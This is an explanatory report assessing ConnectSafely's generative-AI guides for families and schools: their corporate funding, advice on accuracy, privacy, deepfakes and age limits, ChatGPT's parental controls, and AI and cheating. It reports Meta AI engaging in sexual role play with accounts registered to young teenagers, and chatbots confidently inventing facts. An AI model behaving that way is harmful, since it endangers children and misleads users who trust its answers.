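# ConnectSafely's guides to generative AI and ChatGPT for parents and educators

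## Which guides has ConnectSafely published, and who helped pay for them?

ConnectSafely is a nonprofit organisation in Silicon Valley that publishes advice on online safety, privacy and security, much of it for parents and schools. Larry Magid, a technology journalist, and Anne Collier, of the site NetFamilyNews, founded it in 2005. Since 2013 it has run the American side of Safer Internet Day, which more than 100 countries observe each February. On its *About Us* page, ConnectSafely calls itself a voice for research-informed policy, as opposed to "moral panics", and says its job is to help people get the most from technology while managing the risks. Its writing on AI similarly encourages readers to try the tools and check what they produce.

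ConnectSafely has produced less on generative AI than the long list of links on its website suggests. It has one general guide of its own, wrote a second for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and advised on a third that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published under its own name. Meta supports ConnectSafely financially, but it is unclear whether OpenAI does.

Generative AI, which ConnectSafely shortens to GAI, is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. The chatbots that most families encounter, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, run on large language models. A developer trains such a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever a prediction is off. The model can eventually continue almost any text plausibly, and further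 training enables it to answer questions. Because a plausible continuation may be false, chatbots can be fluent but wrong, even now that many can also search the web. ConnectSafely's *Parent and Teen Guide to Generative AI* (2026) gives a similar account in simpler words, but it overstates the role of language models by describing them as an essential part of any generative AI system. Many image generators rely mainly on a different kind of model.

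### The guides in order of date

The earliest item is Magid's (2023) column *I asked ChatGPT to Help Write an AI Safety Guide*, published on April 13, 2023 in the Mercury News, San Jose's daily newspaper. Magid wrote that he was working on a parents' guide and had asked ChatGPT for help. He liked the answer and was tempted to paste it in, but instead quoted it as he would an expert he had interviewed. ChatGPT advised parents to learn the basics, talk with children about benefits and risks, teach them to question what they see, and protect personal information. Most of this advice reappears in the finished guide, but that is weak evidence that it came from ChatGPT, since Magid remarked at the time that it matched what ConnectSafely had been telling parents for years.

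The guide itself took much longer. In a column later in 2023 about a survey for the Family Online Safety Institute, another online-safety nonprofit, Magid mentioned that ConnectSafely was still working on a parents' guide. It was online by August 2024, the date of a stored copy. The current text uses the name Gemini for Google's chatbot, which was called Bard until February 2024, so ConnectSafely either published the guide after that or updated the name later. The evidence places its first appearance between late 2023 and the summer of 2024. The guide is for parents and teenagers and has no byline. ConnectSafely's website files it under the account of Maureen Kochan, the organisation's vice president and chief operations officer, though she may only have posted it.

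The version now online is dated February 1, 2026. Four days later, Magid recommended it to families in ConnectSafely's *Observing Safer Internet Day* (2026), so the date may have been updated mainly for the event rather than because of a rewrite. Much of the text is clearly older. ConnectSafely tells readers that generative AI "will soon be embedded" in products such as Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram and Amazon Alexa, but its guide for Meta, revised nine months earlier, describes generative AI as already available to anyone across Meta's products.

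The one usage figure in the Parent and Teen Guide, that 67% of American teenagers had used or tried generative AI, is similarly dated. It comes from the 2023 survey that the research firm Kantar carried out online among teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, with 1,000 participants each in the United States, Japan and Germany. Magid reported that American parents were then nearly level with their children, at 64%, and that 45% of the teenagers thought their parents knew more about the technology than they did. *What is AI* (2026), a flyer from the Washington research institute Brookings, reports that 91% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said in 2025 that they used generative AI in their personal lives. The two questions differ, so the 24-point gap is at best a rough guide to growth, though the later question sounds, if anything, stricter, because a single try was enough for a yes in 2023. Brookings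 adds that over half of these teenagers regularly talk to an AI friend. The Parent and Teen Guide's list of personal uses covers vacation planning, greeting cards, home decor and savings plans, but nothing like an AI friend.

ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI* is a separate, shorter text that Meta publishes in its Family Center, a website for parents whose children use its apps. The page credits ConnectSafely as the author and dates the latest revision, made "to reflect latest Meta AI updates", to April 29, 2025. About half of the guide is general advice to parents, and the other half introduces Meta's products in a promotional tone. According to the guide, Meta is adding generative AI "to enhance everyone's experiences", and a new voice model gives each user a personalised experience. The guide also explains how to call up Meta AI, the company's chatbot, in a group chat and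 how to make stickers with it.

OpenAI's *AI literacy resources for teens and parents*, published on December 18, 2025, announced two documents, both available on its website. "A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly" explains in plain language how models learn, why they make mistakes and how to manage data and settings. *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* is a few pages of conversation starters that encourage parents to ask their teen to show them, for example, how they would plan a dinner for vegetarian guests with ChatGPT and how they would notice if a confident answer were wrong. OpenAI credits "expert input" from ConnectSafely and from members of its own Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, without saying who contributed what. OpenAI is therefore the author and ConnectSafely an adviser, a weaker role than it had at Meta. In May 2026 OpenAI added a parents' guide to using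 ChatGPT at home, and its short notice of that guide doesn't mention ConnectSafely.

ConnectSafely's guidance for educators is a section of its Parent and Teen Guide. ConnectSafely has no separate guide to AI in the classroom or to ChatGPT. Its *Generative AI* page collects the Parent and Teen Guide, a video for families, a slide show on risks and rewards, and columns and short question-and-answer pieces, including one on how to get the most out of ChatGPT. Its closest thing to a separate piece on school is an opinion piece, *AI and Schoolwork* (Labrie, 2024), which argued that AI does more good than harm to schoolwork. Pierce Labrie was then a high school student on ConnectSafely's Youth Advisory Council.

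### Where the money comes from

ConnectSafely is a small operation. In 2024 it took in $784,500 and spent $673,139, according to ProPublica's *Connectsafely Inc* page, which takes its figures from Form 990, the annual tax return for American charities. Contributions made up $703,602 of the income, and investments made up the rest. Pay and benefits for Magid and Kochan came to $387,087, more than half of all spending. ConnectSafely also lists nine other staff and advisers, including education director Kerry Gallagher, as well as a Youth Advisory Council of twenty teenagers and students.

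The tax return doesn't show who gave the $703,602, because charities may leave contributors' names out of the public copy. An anonymous document, *ConnectSafely 990 analysis*, emphasizes that ConnectSafely recorded its donations as revenue from services through 2023 and as contributions only in 2024. It suggests the earlier method may have been a way of hiding donors. That may be so, but outsiders cannot see the names under the new method either.

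Technology companies are more open about working with ConnectSafely than about what they pay it. *A Glossary of Organizations Tech Firms Work With on Child Online Safety* (Iyer, 2024), which is based on the companies' own disclosures, lists it as a partner of Meta, TikTok, Snap and Discord. Amazon counts it among four nonprofits central to the company's work on healthy online experiences. Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* describes an AI literacy video that teenagers see when they start using Gemini, "endorsed by ConnectSafely" and by the Family Online Safety Institute. Such an endorsement attaches ConnectSafely's name to a product and shows that name to many teenagers who will never open one of its guides. On December 10, 2025, ConnectSafely announced the ride-hailing company Uber as its "newest supporter".

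Most of these companies take part in Safer Internet Day. ConnectSafely (2026) announced a gathering in Sacramento on February 10, 2026, where students would talk with executives from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Discord, Snap, TikTok, Roblox and Amazon Kids. Google, Snap and Roblox helped fund the American events, according to *Unsealed Court Documents Expose Big Tech’s P.R. Strategy Behind ‘Safer Internet Day’* (2026), a statement from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of the industry. The statement also quotes internal TikTok messages from 2019 and 2020 that came out in litigation, including one in which an employee called ConnectSafely's chief executive "a good shield for us going forward". The message is good evidence of what somebody at TikTok hoped to get from the relationship, but not that Magid had agreed to provide it.

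It is less clear whether OpenAI helped pay for the guides. It credited ConnectSafely for the December 2025 guides, sent a speaker to Sacramento and wrote an article for ConnectSafely's Safer Internet Day website. The article promotes OpenAI's parental controls and its age prediction system, which estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18 and applies restrictions accordingly. It also argues for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Neither the article nor the December announcement mentions a payment in either direction. The Tech Oversight Project had good reason to name OpenAI as a funder if it were one, but listed it only as a participant. ConnectSafely's press page has no announcement for OpenAI like the one for Uber.

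The anonymous *ConnectSafely 990 analysis*, however, lists OpenAI among "confirmed supporters", citing ConnectSafely's supporters page and press releases. It gives no amount or date for OpenAI's support, and it is careless elsewhere, dating ConnectSafely's founding to 2015, ten years late. It would not be surprising if OpenAI gave money, since many of its competitors and neighbours do. But advising on a guide and sending a speaker are not payments, so for now OpenAI is best described as a collaborator whose funding of ConnectSafely is unconfirmed.

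### Meta, and the tests of its chatbot

Meta is known to have supported ConnectSafely. *Working the Refs*, an August 2025 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, used Meta's own disclosures to trace the support back to at least 2017. In 2017, Meta said that ConnectSafely received an honorarium as a member of its Safety Advisory Council, a panel of outside groups that the company consults. Magid has said openly that ConnectSafely advises Facebook and receives support from it. Neither organization has said how much support Meta has given.

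The investigators called ConnectSafely a "paid Meta ally", citing repeated occasions on which it had helped the company. When Meta launched Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, Magid compared it to "training wheels for social media and messaging", and he defended it again after more than 100 public health advocates had objected. When Meta opened its virtual-reality network Horizon Worlds to teenagers in 2023, ConnectSafely wrote the parents' guide. Magid may well have believed what he said, since he has taken a relaxed view of new technology for decades and a company looking for a friendly expert would naturally pick one who already agreed with it. The effect on parents is much the same, because sceptics don't get to write the guide in Meta's Family Center.

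The investigators' most serious point concerns the AI guide's statement that Meta AI has guidelines that "tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce", which they took to suggest safeguards for young users. They compared this statement with the results of tests that Wall Street Journal reporters began in January 2025, in which Meta AI engaged in sexual role play with accounts registered to teenagers as young as 13. The Journal reported that Meta had made an exception for romantic role play after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pressed for a less boring chatbot. Meta called the tests manipulative and later restricted sexual role play for accounts registered to minors.

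ConnectSafely's sentence was true in that Meta did have rules for the chatbot. But a parent would read it as reassurance, and on the Journal's evidence that reassurance was wrong for the children the guide was about. Tech Transparency Project produced no evidence that Meta's money shaped the wording. A simpler explanation is that ConnectSafely repeated what Meta had told it, and the guide contains no sign that anyone tried the chatbot from a teenager's account before vouching for it. ConnectSafely kept the line in its revision of April 29, 2025, more than three months after the Journal's reporters had started testing, and changed only the "guidelines" quoted by the investigators to "content standards". The guide does not mention romantic or sexual role play.

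In response to the investigation, Meta spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw said that all the groups disclose Meta's support on their websites, and that Meta discloses the partnerships in places such as its Family Center. This is partly convincing, but the page for the Meta guide, which has ConnectSafely's name at the top and lists an author, doesn't mention funding. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, also left out the funding when she cited ConnectSafely's guide to Instagram in a 2023 court declaration against a Utah social media law. She described Meta and ConnectSafely as collaborators. ConnectSafely did not respond to the investigators' questions.

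The investigators did record one occasion when ConnectSafely publicly criticised Meta while Meta was funding it. In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme and cut back its moderation of posts. ConnectSafely and other members of the Safety Advisory Council objected, in mild terms, that the decision had "profound implications that warrant careful scrutiny".

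## What do the guides say about accuracy, privacy, deepfakes and age limits?

ConnectSafely's Parent and Teen Guide covers each of these risks in a paragraph or less. Its advice on habits, such as checking an answer before relying on it, is still useful. The guide is much less useful to a family that needs a minimum age, a setting to change or a phone number to call.

### Accuracy

In the Parent and Teen Guide, ConnectSafely warns that language models sometimes include false "facts", and asks readers to confirm anything important with a government website, an academic journal or a well-respected news outlet. The Meta guide has the same advice in fewer words.

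Magid had already found such errors when he first asked ChatGPT about himself. It correctly listed several publications he had written for, but added a couple he had not. At one point its answer included an Emmy award he had never won. By April 2023 a newer version had dropped the Emmy but still listed him as a former Wall Street Journal writer. Magid thought most of the errors were minor, and remarked that other people might not notice them. A stranger following ConnectSafely's advice would find no government website or academic journal that lists Magid's past employers. They would have to search the Journal's archive for his byline, and finding nothing would not quite prove that he never wrote for the paper. The advice works better for questions about vaccines or tax deadlines than for questions about a living person who is only slightly famous.

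Magid attributed the errors to "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the models repeat false information they have picked up, but this is only part of the explanation. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper published by OpenAI, proves that ordinary training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. The proof compares writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid answers has in effect judged every candidate. If a model can't reliably judge answers about an obscure fact that follows no pattern, it can't reliably write them either. (A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but nobody would use it.) So the false claim that Magid won an Emmy may not have come from any web page.

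Newer models can answer far more questions correctly, but some still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. In November 2026 the firm put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, at 59%. Its late October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

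The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it can be much higher than the share of its replies that are false. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines the other 12. Its hallucination rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, although only 18% of its replies were false. The test is also unusually hard. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that the questions were filtered to challenge the leading models, which must answer without web search or other tools. A teenager asking ChatGPT about photosynthesis is much less likely to get a false answer than 59% suggests. But the gap between 4% and 59% is large, and ConnectSafely's advice treats all chatbots as equally likely to give a false answer instead of declining.

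The most practical advice on accuracy is in OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*. ConnectSafely notes that not all systems report where their information came from. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT can misread or misquote a source it links to, so readers should open the link and check that it supports the claim. Its guide works through three invented errors, including an out-of-date number of questions on a history exam. But OpenAI overstates its product's abilities when it describes AI models as "very good at explaining why they did what they did". A chatbot generates its explanation the same way as its answer, so the explanation can be just as wrong. OpenAI also suggests asking "Are you sure?", which is a weak check for the same reason, though it adds that readers should then verify the details elsewhere.

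### Privacy

ConnectSafely advises readers to keep Social Security numbers and financial information out of chatbots, and to use one from a known, reputable company if they want to discuss a medical or mental health condition. It adds that a subpoena or similar legal process can force a company to disclose the information it holds.

That last warning has proved right. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The people who wrote those chats were not parties to the case.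 Deleting a chat is still sensible, but a court may already have ordered the company to keep it.

The use of what people type to train AI is a more everyday concern, and the Parent and Teen Guide does not mention it. ConnectSafely's Meta guide explains that a company may use this text to improve its AI, and more broadly advises readers to enter nothing they wouldn't want to share with others. OpenAI's family guide points to the settings for training and memory and invites teenagers to "choose what feels right", but does not explain what happens if they choose nothing.

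By default, OpenAI may train on a teenager's conversations. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, lists the setting that allows this, "Improve the model for everyone", as enabled. Saved memories, which let ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations in later ones, are also on in most places. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can switch both off. It is better to do so early because a request to delete data only keeps it out of future training, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also found the settings for personalised advertising already on when it created teen accounts, although its testers saw no advertisements on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

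ConnectSafely's advice about health looks less adequate now that a "known and reputable company" offers to hold health records. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible American teenagers can connect Apple Health data and supported medical records to ChatGPT. The feature is on by default, but it receives no data until the teenager picks a source, signs in and grants permission. If a linked parent turns it off, OpenAI deletes the synced data but keeps existing chats. Families would do better to decide beforehand whether to connect this data than to rely on a company's reputation.

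### Deepfakes

The Parent and Teen Guide has two short passages on deepfakes. ConnectSafely warns that people with bad intentions can use AI to make false images, video and audio, and describes how such material can embarrass, impersonate or bully somebody by showing them in situations that never happened. The Meta guide focuses more on recognising AI images. Meta puts a visible watermark on realistic pictures from its own image generator, but ConnectSafely rightly cautions that people can also upload unlabelled pictures made with other tools. OpenAI's family guide doesn't cover deepfakes.

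None of the three guides tells families what to do when their own child is the victim of a deepfake. This is the most serious gap in their advice on the four risks. Parents most need help with sexual images of a child, which are often made by a classmate from an ordinary photograph with a "nudify" app. The Parent and Teen Guide mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual images only to note that AI is helping to combat them.

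*AI & Child Safety Online* (2025), a short tip sheet from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), gives the instructions missing from the guides. It advises parents to stay calm and focus on the harm to the child rather than on how the picture was made. It then advises them to report the picture to the police and to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's national reporting service, which also takes calls on 1-800-843-5678. NCMEC refers families to its free Take It Down service for help getting the picture offline.

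Take It Down, which opened in February 2023, calculates a hash of the picture on the family's own phone or computer, so nobody has to send the picture in. A hash is a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file. NCMEC passes it to participating companies, which search their services for matching files. The method does not work on websites that have not joined, and it may miss edited copies of the image.

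Since May 2026 families have also had a legal right to removal under the Take It Down Act, a federal law separate from the NCMEC service of the same name. When President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, it immediately became a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries, with heavier penalties if the person is a minor. Online platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way to request removal. Once a platform receives a valid request from the victim, or from someone authorised to act for them, it has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline, so it helps if parents keep a record of when they sent the request. The law was written with public posts in mind, and may do less about a picture that pupils share in a private chat.

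ConnectSafely could have included nearly all of this. Its guide is dated February 1, 2026, when NCMEC's service was almost three years old and the act had been law for more than eight months.

### Minimum ages

ConnectSafely writes that "parents and teens should know" the minimum age requirements but doesn't say what they are. The Meta guide is worse because it describes Meta AI as "available to everyone". OpenAI's family guide doesn't give ChatGPT's minimum age either, although OpenAI sets it.

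OpenAI's minimum age is 13, or higher in countries where the law requires it. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone under 18 also needs permission from a parent or guardian, but the sign-up process does not check for it. Google also set 13 as the usual minimum for Gemini, but in 2025 it began opening the chatbot to younger children whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service. Meta AI had the same minimum as Facebook and Instagram, 13, and as of 2025 American teenagers of that age could generally sign up without a parent's consent.

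Children can get around a minimum age by entering a false birthday, so OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. Since August 18, 2026, anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra restrictions. For everyone else, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and the general topics they discuss. If the estimate is under 18, OpenAI moves the account into the teen version and notifies the user by email.

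The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company. Persona requires a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account.

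For families, the worse of the system's two possible mistakes is treating a child as an adult. It did this about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarised in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. At that rate, roughly one minor in eight would get the adult version.

The Youth AI Safety Institute had worse results. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places, and they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns over time, and the test used too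 few accounts to estimate an error rate, but it is hard to see why a plain statement of age should need weeks of confirmation. A parent who sees ChatGPT addressing their child as a 13-year-old might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the protections are on.

### Linked accounts and what parents can see

ConnectSafely's guide doesn't mention ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, four months before the date on the guide. To set them up, a parent opens Settings in their own ChatGPT account, chooses "Parental controls" and then "Add family member", and enters the teenager's email address or phone number. The controls take effect once the teenager accepts the invitation. A teenager can also invite a parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent at a time, though a parent can link to several teenagers.

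The parent can then change settings that the teenager cannot change back while the accounts remain linked. These are the main ones outside schoolwork, with their defaults as OpenAI lists them:

| Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds filters for sensitive or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
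| Reference saved memories | Lets ChatGPT personalise replies with saved details | On in most regions |
| Health | Allows connections to health data | On where available |
| Voice Mode | Allows spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Allows the teenager to create and edit images | On |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at times the parent chooses | Off |

A parent who links the accounts and stops there has therefore not limited training, memory or late-night use.

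Linking accounts does not let a parent see a teenager's chats, chat history or live activity, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript. A parent may get a safety notification in three situations: a serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or the closure of the account over conversations about violence. In the first two, trained reviewers look at the case before OpenAI alerts the parent. The notification briefly describes the type of concern without quoting the chats. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a teenager who expects a parent to read every line will probably take difficult questions elsewhere, but it means that parents depend heavily on the alerts arriving.

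In the institute's tests, parents often received no alert. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. During several weeks of wider testing, two longer-running accounts produced four alerts. Two of these alerts were sent before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two, sent after the launch, arrived within an hour but didn't include the time of the conversation that triggered them.

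OpenAI disputes the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and then added the requirement to a help article. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't give a number.

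The objection weakens the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on a long history of worrying chats. The accounts with such a history had also been linked for weeks, so the delay could explain much of the pattern. The delay does not explain the lack of alerts on accounts that had been linked for more than three hours, or an alert that took three days. Parents should assume that the first few hours are not covered, and should not take the absence of an alert after that as a sign that all is well.

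Teenagers can also get around the controls without much skill. They can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent, but the alerts stop and the parent loses control of the settings. The institute's testers got around quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. The controls also apply only to the linked account, so they don't cover a second account the parent doesn't know about.

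OpenAI's own advice to families mentions few of these limits, but its *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* suggests that parents ask how their teenager would want them to respond to a safety alert, which is worth asking even if they never receive one.

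## What do the guides tell students and teachers about cheating?

ConnectSafely's Parent and Teen Guide says students may use AI to brainstorm or narrow a research topic if they can verify the information, but what it produces "is not a substitute for original work". Teachers decide what is allowed, because some schools ban AI entirely and others encourage it for research. The guide says students whose teachers allow AI should be honest about using it, cite their sources and make sure the work is accurate.

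ConnectSafely gives two reasons for this advice. Handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own is dishonest because it deceives the teacher, and using AI can keep students from developing the skills an assignment was meant to build. These reasons don't always apply together. A student who openly admits that ChatGPT wrote her essay has deceived nobody, but she hasn't practised writing. If she secretly has it format her bibliography, she may have broken a rule but missed very little practice. ConnectSafely says more about honesty than about the loss of skills, which gets a single sentence.

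### Magid's question to ChatGPT

While working on the guide in 2023, Magid asked ChatGPT whether he could use its text as if he had written it. It replied that this was "generally acceptable" as long as he had interacted with it properly and given input to guide the result. Almost anyone who types a request would meet that condition. Magid decided against copying, even though OpenAI's owners might not mind, because it felt like plagiarism or at least dishonesty. He suspected that many teachers would object too, as would his editors, who were paying for original work. So he quoted ChatGPT and named it as the source.

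Magid's reasoning is more useful to a student than the guide's brief instruction to be honest. OpenAI can give up any claim to the words, but it can't give permission on behalf of the teacher, who reads an essay to find out what the student can do. Magid's solution has a weakness, because naming a chatbot shows where the words came from but doesn't give any reason to believe them. A student therefore needs to cite the chatbot for borrowed wording or ideas, and a proper source for each fact.

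### Does help from AI get in the way of learning?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned roughly 1,000 high school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints but not answers, or no AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

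Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. If students without AI averaged 60 marks, the chatbot users would average about 50. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students whose chatbot gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and did about as well on the test. In both AI groups, homework marks would have led parents to greatly overestimate how much their children had learned.

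Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The researchers gave 191 of them an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if they typed "answer?", and gave the other 163 no help. When both groups then worked on the same problems without help, those who had used AI did worse and showed less persistence. Anyone in either group who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct one, so the people without AI also got solutions, but only after trying.

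The effect may also show up in ordinary study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. They used differences in how easily problems could be handed to a chatbot and in whether students were supervised. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned. This is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not control who used AI, but it covers nearly three years of real work.

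ConnectSafely was right to worry about skills and could now say so more firmly. The studies are much weaker evidence about the use it approves of, because they mostly concern people who got answers to mathematics problems, while a student who asks for essay topics still has to write the essay.

### How students use AI for schoolwork

Many teenagers use AI to get answers as well as to brainstorm. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Of these users, 45% brainstormed with it and 40% asked for feedback on an answer they had written, but 31% got an answer from AI and rewrote it to sound like them, and 25% used the answer as it was.

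That last group is about one in six of all teenagers. Not all of them were cheating, since some teachers may have allowed it and "schoolwork" includes practice questions as well as essays. Students who rewrite an answer in their own voice are harder to reconcile with ConnectSafely's advice, unless they tell the teacher.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey for the Pew Research Center, found lower use. As of autumn 2025, 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. The difference between this figure and Common Sense Media's 70% does not cleanly measure growth, because Common Sense Media asked about AI tools in general, including writing assistants such as Grammarly. In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers also thought that students at their school used AI to cheat at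 least somewhat often, but this measures their beliefs about classmates rather than actual cheating.

Common Sense Media is warier than ConnectSafely of brainstorming with AI. It suggests that getting ideas from AI makes homework easier to begin but could weaken a teenager's ability to start difficult tasks and think of new ideas. In its survey, 38% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork agreed they came up with fewer ideas of their own because AI was available. This figure is self-reported, and Common Sense Media calls for more research.

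Telling students to check with their teachers is sensible, but it works only if the teacher has a rule that students can understand. In the same survey, 35% of teenagers did not know or understand their school's rules on AI, and 28% said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher. Only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and should not use AI. Blocking AI does not replace a clear rule, because students can switch to their own devices. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a device of their own.

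### AI-text detectors

The Parent and Teen Guide doesn't mention AI-text detectors, although a false accusation is one of the more likely ways for an honest student to get into trouble over AI. Detectors estimate the probability that AI wrote a text. Unlike plagiarism checkers, they can't show an original that the student copied, so their results are hard to disprove.

*A Guide to AI in Schools* (Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with AI detectors. The guide, from MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, draws on more than 90 interviews with teachers, administrators and students. One science teacher said a detector rated a student's essay 70% likely to be AI, although the student had written it without AI in a support class, with help from the teacher's colleague. Another teacher said the tools had a high rate of false alarms for non-native English speakers, and a third said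 correcting an essay with Grammarly often triggered them. The guide also cites an earlier Common Sense Media study in which Black teenagers were about twice as likely as their peers to report that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

This is good evidence that false accusations happen and that some students face more of them, but it does not show how common they are. Even a low error rate would matter. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays, a teacher who ran 120 honest essays through it for each of ten assignments would get 24 false alarms over the year.

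Detectors also miss cheating. One student told the interviewers that he ran his chatbot essays through a detector, changed whatever it flagged and was never caught.

*Dos and Don'ts of AI in the Classroom*, from the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, advises against using "AI monitoring tools" for disciplinary or grading decisions. The term appears to cover detectors. Teachers have better ways to check. Some look at the version history in Google Docs, which shows whether a student pasted in large blocks of text. It can also help honest students show how their essays developed, so they benefit from writing in a program that keeps one. An English teacher in the MIT guide talks to students about each paper and asks what they would focus on if they could revise it once more.

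### What ConnectSafely offers teachers

The Parent and Teen Guide suggests that educators think about how AI could encourage creativity and original work, but gives no example. In October 2025, Kerry Gallagher, ConnectSafely's education director, returned to the subject in *Use of AI Increases in Schools and in the Workplace*. The article cites a finding from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, that the share of students using AI had risen from 70% to 86%. Gallagher urges educators to take "concrete steps" to model and teach effective use, but does not name any. The article is a few paragraphs long and appears to be Gallagher's only piece for ConnectSafely on AI in the classroom.

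The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) gives more specific advice. Education Week (2026) reports that NCTE suggests teachers who use AI to create an assignment tell their students so, which is a simple way to model honesty. NCTE also recommends a clear class policy on when and how students may use AI in writing, and lessons on how to cite it.

The American Federation of Teachers, the other large union, wanted a "seat at the table" with AI companies in the summer of 2025. By May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for limits on students' use of AI, according to *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). ConnectSafely's remark that teachers are divided still holds.

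### An essay with AI for ideas only

Suppose a ninth-grade teacher assigns an essay on who is most to blame for the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet* and allows AI only for ideas. ConnectSafely's advice settles the clearest cases. A student may ask ChatGPT for a list of possible culprits, but she should tell the teacher and check any quotations against the play. She may not hand in paragraphs ChatGPT wrote.

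It is often unclear whether a student's use of AI is cheating. A student might ask for an outline, which is arguably just a set of ideas in order, or write an essay and then have AI edit it, as 35% of teenagers in the Pew survey had done with their own writing. The Parent and Teen Guide covers neither outlining nor editing, and the teacher may not have thought about them either. Sara Falls, an English teacher in San Francisco, told the MIT interviewers that she had expected her department to write a simple ban, but her colleagues began to ask whether using Grammarly would break it.

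The most useful idea in the MIT guide is to start from what the assignment is meant to teach. One mathematics teacher doesn't allow technology until students understand what a basic graph looks like, then allows graphing calculators when the aim is to interpret graphs. Another teacher let students illustrate a mock newspaper from the late 1800s with AI images, as long as they cited them, because the assignment wasn't meant to teach illustration. An AI outline does the student's work for her if the *Romeo and Juliet* essay is practice in building an argument, while a spelling correction would do so only if the assignment were meant to teach spelling.

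A rule for this essay might look like this:

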